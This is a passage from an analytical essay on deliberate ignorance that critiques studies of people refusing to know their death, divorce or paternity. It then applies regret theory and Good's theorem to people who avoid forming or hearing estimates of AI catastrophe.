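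They also used marriage as a sign of closeness to divorce, but they misread their own table. In the text, they report that 84.0% of married and 87.6% of unmarried people "would like to know" whether their marriage will end in divorce, and they count this as support. In the table, these are the shares who would *not* want to know. Married people were therefore less likely to refuse, which goes against the prediction. The difference disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics, so it is weak evidence either way. The question also asked everyone to imagine being newly married, so their real marital status is a poor guide to how close divorce felt.

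### The paternity study

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero reported in 2024 that, in the same interviews, only 4% of fathers in each country said they had ordered a DNA test to check that a child was theirs. Among men without children, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order one if they were married with a three-year-old. They take the difference as support for the time-to-event hypothesis, because fathers are closer to the possible regret.

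However, the interviewers asked fathers "Have you ordered a test" but asked childless men whether they would order one, so the comparison is between actions and hypothetical answers. It is much easier to say yes to a hypothetical paternity test than to buy one, pluck a hair from a child's head and risk a marriage. Most of the childless men who said they would test also said they wouldn't tell their wives, and Germany has banned such secret testing since 2009. To test the hypothesis fairly, the interviewers could have asked fathers the hypothetical question too.

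Fathers may also have skipped the test because they felt no need for it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero reject this explanation because Germans guessed that about 10% of fathers are mistaken about their paternity, and Spaniards guessed 20%. But a man can think that many other men are mistaken and still trust his own partner. Such a man would expect to learn little from the test, so not buying it isn't a choice to stay ignorant.

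The study repeated the tests of risk and insurance and mostly found larger differences. Men who avoided risk with gains were 8.7 points more likely not to want a test than men who sought risk. For losses, the gap was 2.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Between insured and uninsured men, the overall gap was 9.2 points. But these figures combine fathers, nearly all of whom had not tested, with childless men, a third of whom said they would. If fathers made up 65% of insured men and 45% of uninsured men, for example, that difference alone would produce about six of the nine points. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero say the results were consistent across the two groups, but they don't report them separately.

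### Fear of losing control

In *Embodied Irrationality?*, the philosophers Arfini and Magnani (2021) accept that anticipated regret leads people to refuse to know their future, and suggest that people expect to regret losing their autonomy. A couple who knew for certain that they would divorce might feel that nothing they did could save the marriage. If they don't know, they can still feel that their choices matter, and so keep the hope that leads them to try.

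Arfini and Magnani use this idea to separate reasonable refusals from unreasonable ones. Amanda could take a test for a gene that raises her risk of a disease she may never get. If she tests positive, she may start living as though she were certain to fall ill, so they think she is right to avoid the test. Beatrice is already ill but has no diagnosis. Her illness limits her whether or not she knows its name, and a diagnosis would help her take control, so avoiding a diagnosis would be a mistake.

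The account explains why a prediction of divorce might trouble people more than its practical consequences would justify. But its support comes from argument and from rereading the earlier survey. If fear of losing control were the main motive, people should be less willing to know about events they can influence. A couple can influence their marriage more than the date of their death, yet about the same share of people refused to know about each. But divorce is less terrible than death, so fear of losing control could explain why about as many people refused to know about it.

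### When people seek out bad news

People sometimes look for painful facts they can't use. Shani and Zeelenberg (2026) argue in *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* that they do this to end uncertainty. Tel Aviv University's *Why We Sometimes Avoid the Truth and Other Times Can’t Stop Looking* includes the examples of shoppers who check the price of something they have already bought, and Israeli families who wanted to learn what had happened to their relatives after the October 7, 2023 attack. The choice to seek or avoid such facts depends on whether people can bear the truth and whether they can bear not knowing it.

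Earlier experiments show that people who suspect bad news can find it easier to face than not knowing. In *When ignorance is not bliss*, Shani, Tykocinski and Zeelenberg (2008) told 73 students that they had just missed a lottery whose prizes were all gone. The students could wait up to three minutes to learn whether they would have won. Half of those with a one-in-three chance of having missed a prize waited to the end, compared with about a quarter of those with a one-in-78 chance.

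Minimax regret can't explain this difference if the values stay the same, because the rule ignores probabilities. A further experiment suggests that the values change. Sixty other students imagined that they had forgotten to send in a lottery ticket, and rated their discomfort from 0 to 10. The average was 5.9 if they had little reason to think the ticket had won, 7.4 if they had strong reason to think so, and 6.3 if they knew it had. For students with a strong suspicion, the worst answer, that the ticket had won, would have reduced discomfort by about 1 point. For those with a weak suspicion, it would have increased discomfort slightly, though that difference was too small to be reliable.

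The regret theory can account for this result because it defines the value of each answer relative to how the person feels while ignorant. But if suspicion can make even the worst answer a relief, researchers can't use the theory to predict a person's choice without first measuring those feelings.

Suspicion may also explain why people who refuse one kind of bad news seek out another. Godwin, Sianipar and Takwin (2025), in *Regulatory Focus and Deliberate Ignorance*, asked 114 Indonesian students to imagine that a friend had seen their partner holding hands with a stranger and had sent a photo. Only five (4.4%) said they would leave it unopened, while 48.2% would skip reviews of a film they were waiting to see. Though painful, the photo could help them decide whether to end the relationship. But the news was also about as close in time as news can be, and the time-to-event hypothesis predicts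 that more of them would leave the photo unopened.

Few people suspect when they will die, so not knowing probably bothers them little from day to day. But even a strong suspicion doesn't always make people want to find out. Some women with worsening breast cancer symptoms put off seeing a doctor.

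## Declining to learn estimates of AI catastrophe

People who worry about artificial intelligence often ask each other for their p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people would rather not make such an estimate or hear anyone else's. Their reasons can sound much like those of people who don't want to know when they will die.

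But people would learn much less from a p(doom) than from the date of their death, which would end the uncertainty. A p(doom) is mostly somebody's opinion, and experts disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The danger from AI is also shared, so one person's ignorance can affect everybody else. And people can partly change the outcome through research, regulation and decisions about what to build, whereas nobody could change the date offered in the surveys in Germany and Spain.

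People can decline to form their own estimate, decline to hear other people's, or limit how often they think about the subject. Limiting how often they think about it isn't ignorance, because someone who has settled on 20% and doesn't think about it at weekends still knows their estimate. Declining to form an estimate is deliberate ignorance only if the question matters to the person and answering it would take almost no effort, but a careful answer can take weeks of reading. Declining to hear an estimate fits the definition better because hearing one takes seconds.

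These estimates are also getting harder to avoid. Anyone who saw the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* in September 2026 learned one before they could decide whether they wanted to. The researcher was Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards.

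### What the polls measure

There seems to be no study of how many people decline to form or hear an estimate of AI catastrophe. Polls about worry don't measure this, because a worried person may read every forecast they can find or none. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, for example, asked adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The psychiatric literature has the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines its subject as fear, anxiety and stress that come from too little understanding of AI or control over it, and people in that state may seek out estimates or avoid them.

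Polls that ask for a probability have a different weakness. In a discussion of *24 of the us public is now aware of ai xrisk*, the pollster reports that many people gave a number for extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. So these answers don't show whether people who gave a number already had an estimate, or whether people who said "don't know" had decided not to have one.

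Researchers could measure avoidance fairly easily by offering participants a sealed page of expert estimates and asking whether they want to open it. They could also vary whether the page suggests something useful participants could do.

### What people say about themselves

Without measurements, the best evidence is what people have written about their own reluctance. In 2022, a contributor to an online forum tried to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 50 years. They wrote that their heart pounded, that they kept flinching from the task, and that it was easier to imagine worlds they didn't live in. Their first estimate was 80%. A week later they cut it to between 20% and 40%, because the first figure had included futures they dreaded other than extinction, such as a few people owning all the AI.

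The writer already believed that humanity was doomed, and found it more comfortable to say so vaguely than to commit to a figure. This isn't quite a fear of bad news. Nor is it deliberate ignorance, since the writer did produce a number, and working out what it meant made them less pessimistic.

A blogger who would rather not talk about AI comes closer to the definition. They reasoned that if they studied the subject and concluded that the world would end in ten years, they would be miserable and probably unable to help. They didn't want to conclude that AI wasn't a serious risk either, because they felt people around them punished honest disagreement. They planned to tell anyone who asked at a party that they had never really thought about it.

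The blogger clearly cares about the question, but said that forming a view would take a long time, so they couldn't get the information without effort. They also still listened to other people, and said in reply to comments that they defer to mainstream AI experts, who seemed to be growing more concerned. Anticipated regret adds little to the explanation, because every answer the blogger could imagine was worse than not having one. Like the soccer fan who doesn't want to hear the score, they would decline to learn the answer under any sensible decision rule.

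Other people refuse because they object to the question, not because they fear the answer. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term because it is ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years, within two centuries, or if someone builds superintelligence, and these could have very different probabilities. King also thinks the term persuades nobody, but approves of explicit probabilities in general. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich turned down a survey that asked researchers for the probability of extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich thought many of its questions took the existential threat for granted.

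Some people, by contrast, can't stop looking for estimates. A content writer who feared losing their job to a chatbot began reading about AI, came across predictions of extinction, and then spent every free moment searching for other people's estimates. They compared it to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. Shani and Zeelenberg's idea that people seek painful facts to end uncertainty may explain both why the search began and why it continued, since another disputed estimate can't end the uncertainty.

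The content writer struggled less with what to believe than with how much attention to give it. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay by a parent who considers catastrophe very likely, treats these as separate questions. The parent asks whether someone who correctly believes the danger is great, but arranges never to think about it, is any better off than someone who doesn't believe it. The parent argues that people should spend some of their time thinking about the danger, but not all of it, and that most people spend far too little.

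The essay also describes how fear may tempt people to raise their estimates, because uncertainty is hard to live with and someone with no hope left has less to lose from more bad news. If that is common, discomfort could make some people's estimates too high and make others refuse to form one.

### Whether fear of death keeps people from listening

Some campaigners believe that people ignore warnings about extinction because they can't bear to think about dying. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) base this on terror management theory, the theory that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

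The test doesn't show that fear of death was the reason. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations: people underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. People may also simply not believe the warning. The same paper cites polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to hear about it.

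Fear of death may also make people exaggerate AI risk. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes a father who thought that people suppress the knowledge that they will die, project the fear onto the world, and so turn plausible concerns into existential crises, but it leaves open whether he was right. If suppressed fear can make one person ignore AI risk and another exaggerate it, the theory can't predict who will do which unless someone measures the fear separately.

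### Why looking away doesn't justify a lower estimate

Avoiding estimates of AI catastrophe may spare a person some dread, but it gives them no reason to think the danger is small. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% but thinks that if they studied the question properly, they would be equally likely to end up at 20% or 2%. The average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. If they trust the judgment they would reach by studying, their estimate should already be 11%, even if they never study the question.

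A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. They can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election expects the morning paper to make them surer, but the likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall. The rule does limit how likely a large rise can be. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% can't give more than a one-in-ten chance to being at 10% after reading up on the subject, because a greater chance would by itself push the average above 1%. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 2% chance to later being at 50% or below.

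One philosopher noticed he had broken this rule. In 2021 he published a report that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would have built sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built (0.05/0.65). But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8% chance would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

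The argument works only if the later worry would be justified. People with a fear of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a worry will be justified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Someone planning to attend a similar talk could therefore expect to leave more worried. Whether they should be more worried beforehand depends on whether such talks inform people or merely persuade them, which can't be determined from a survey before and after the event.

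The blogger who feared a depressing conclusion can still choose not to study AI, but that choice gives them no reason to assume the danger is low.

### When an estimate is worth having

Under Good's theorem, information has instrumental value only if it could change a decision. Suppose a person whose p(doom) is 10% would switch to a career in AI safety if it rose above 25%. In invented units, the value of switching is 100 times p(doom), for the good it might do, minus 25 for the lost salary and the training. At 10%, that value is −15, so the person does not switch.

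| What the person could learn | Possible new estimates | What they would do | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 5% or 15%, equally likely | stay either way | 0 |
| Strong evidence | 40% (one chance in four), otherwise 0% | change career at 40%, stay at 0% | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 |

Both kinds of evidence leave the average at 10%, as the rule requires. Most news about p(doom) is probably weak evidence, because experts disagree so much that one more estimate rarely changes anyone's view by much, so a person who skips it loses little. Strong evidence is more likely to come from a serious incident or from a person's first careful look at the question. It can therefore make sense to study the question once and then ignore most of the daily estimates.

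Dread can still lead someone to refuse strong evidence. Suppose learning that the risk was 40% caused someone 18 units of misery, and learning that it was 0% brought 2 units of relief. They would gain 0.75 on average by finding out. But someone following minimax regret would refuse, because finding out would leave them 3 worse off (15 − 18) if the risk was 40% and only 2 better off if it was 0%.

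Many private citizens have no such decision to make. The content writer who collected estimates felt unable to do anything about AI and found it harder to save money or look for a better job. For someone in that position, more estimates mostly add dread.

### When other people pay for the ignorance

The calculation is very different for someone who builds or regulates AI. Suppose an official could respond to the strong evidence with a rule worth 15 units to each of a million people. Looking would then be worth an average of 3.75 million units to the public, far more than the 18 units of dread it would cause the official. The official might still prefer not to look, because they would feel the dread while most of the benefit went to other people.

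Nobody knows how many people in such jobs avoid the question. Hubinger, who works at a leading AI company, publicly gave an estimate. The forum contributor who flinched from their own estimate suspected that researchers with low estimates were doing the same, partly because their income depended on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned. This could be because some of them avoid the subject, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study safety. Someone can also arrive at a low estimate by considering the arguments and finding them weak.

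One person's ignorance may also spread to others if it makes things worse for them. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) tested this in *Heads in the Sand* with 465 people in Nottingham. Participants wore headphones and knew that their group might have to listen to several minutes of human screams at the end of the session. Each could find out at the start whether the screams were coming, or wait. Each person who chose to find out made any screams slightly quieter for the whole group, so waiting harmed others as well as oneself. Still, 29% chose to wait.

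The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier session had avoided finding out, and told the others 20%. Avoidance was 33% in the first case and 24% in the second (p = 0.045). The likely reason is that ignorance made the bad news worse. Participants who expected many others to avoid it also expected louder screams, and thought they would feel worse on learning that the screams were coming. They expected to feel no different about good news, which counts against simple conformity. (A few participants said they would be happier to learn that screams were coming, but leaving them out strengthened the result.)

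The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to one message or the other, and there were only 17 sessions. When people were asked what they would do for each possible share of others avoiding the news, 42% always chose to find out and 9% never did. About 21% avoided the news only if enough others did, and 19% looked only if many others avoided it.

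Similarly, if most people ignore the danger from AI, it may grow and become harder to face. But in the experiment, looking automatically turned down the volume, whereas learning an estimate of AI catastrophe reduces the danger only if the person then does something useful. A private citizen may not know what to do.

People sometimes plan to act on bad news about AI when there is an obvious step to take. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 workers in Germany and told a random group what share of their job's core tasks a machine could do. On average, workers had underestimated this share. Among those in highly automatable jobs, the news raised the stated likelihood of retraining for a new career by 5.2 percentage points and of taking further training by 4.6 points. It had no clear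 effect on people in safer jobs, who had less reason to change their plans. Employers reacted similarly in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), where information about automation raised the share planning more staff training by about 5 points, from 76%.

The response may depend on the country or on what people see as the remedy. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and gave some of them similar information, but found no effect on their intentions to retrain or switch occupations. Those who got worse news than they expected became more interested in joining a union, and the information affected how much tax and redistribution people wanted. These workers seem to have looked to other people for protection rather than to new skills.

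Neither the scream experiment nor the automation studies involved estimates of p(doom). The automation studies don't measure avoidance, because the researchers gave people the information without asking whether they wanted it. They also recorded only what people intended to do, and intending to take a course is easier than taking one. Workers who fear automation know they can take a course, but someone who learns that extinction is more likely than they thought has no equally obvious way to respond.
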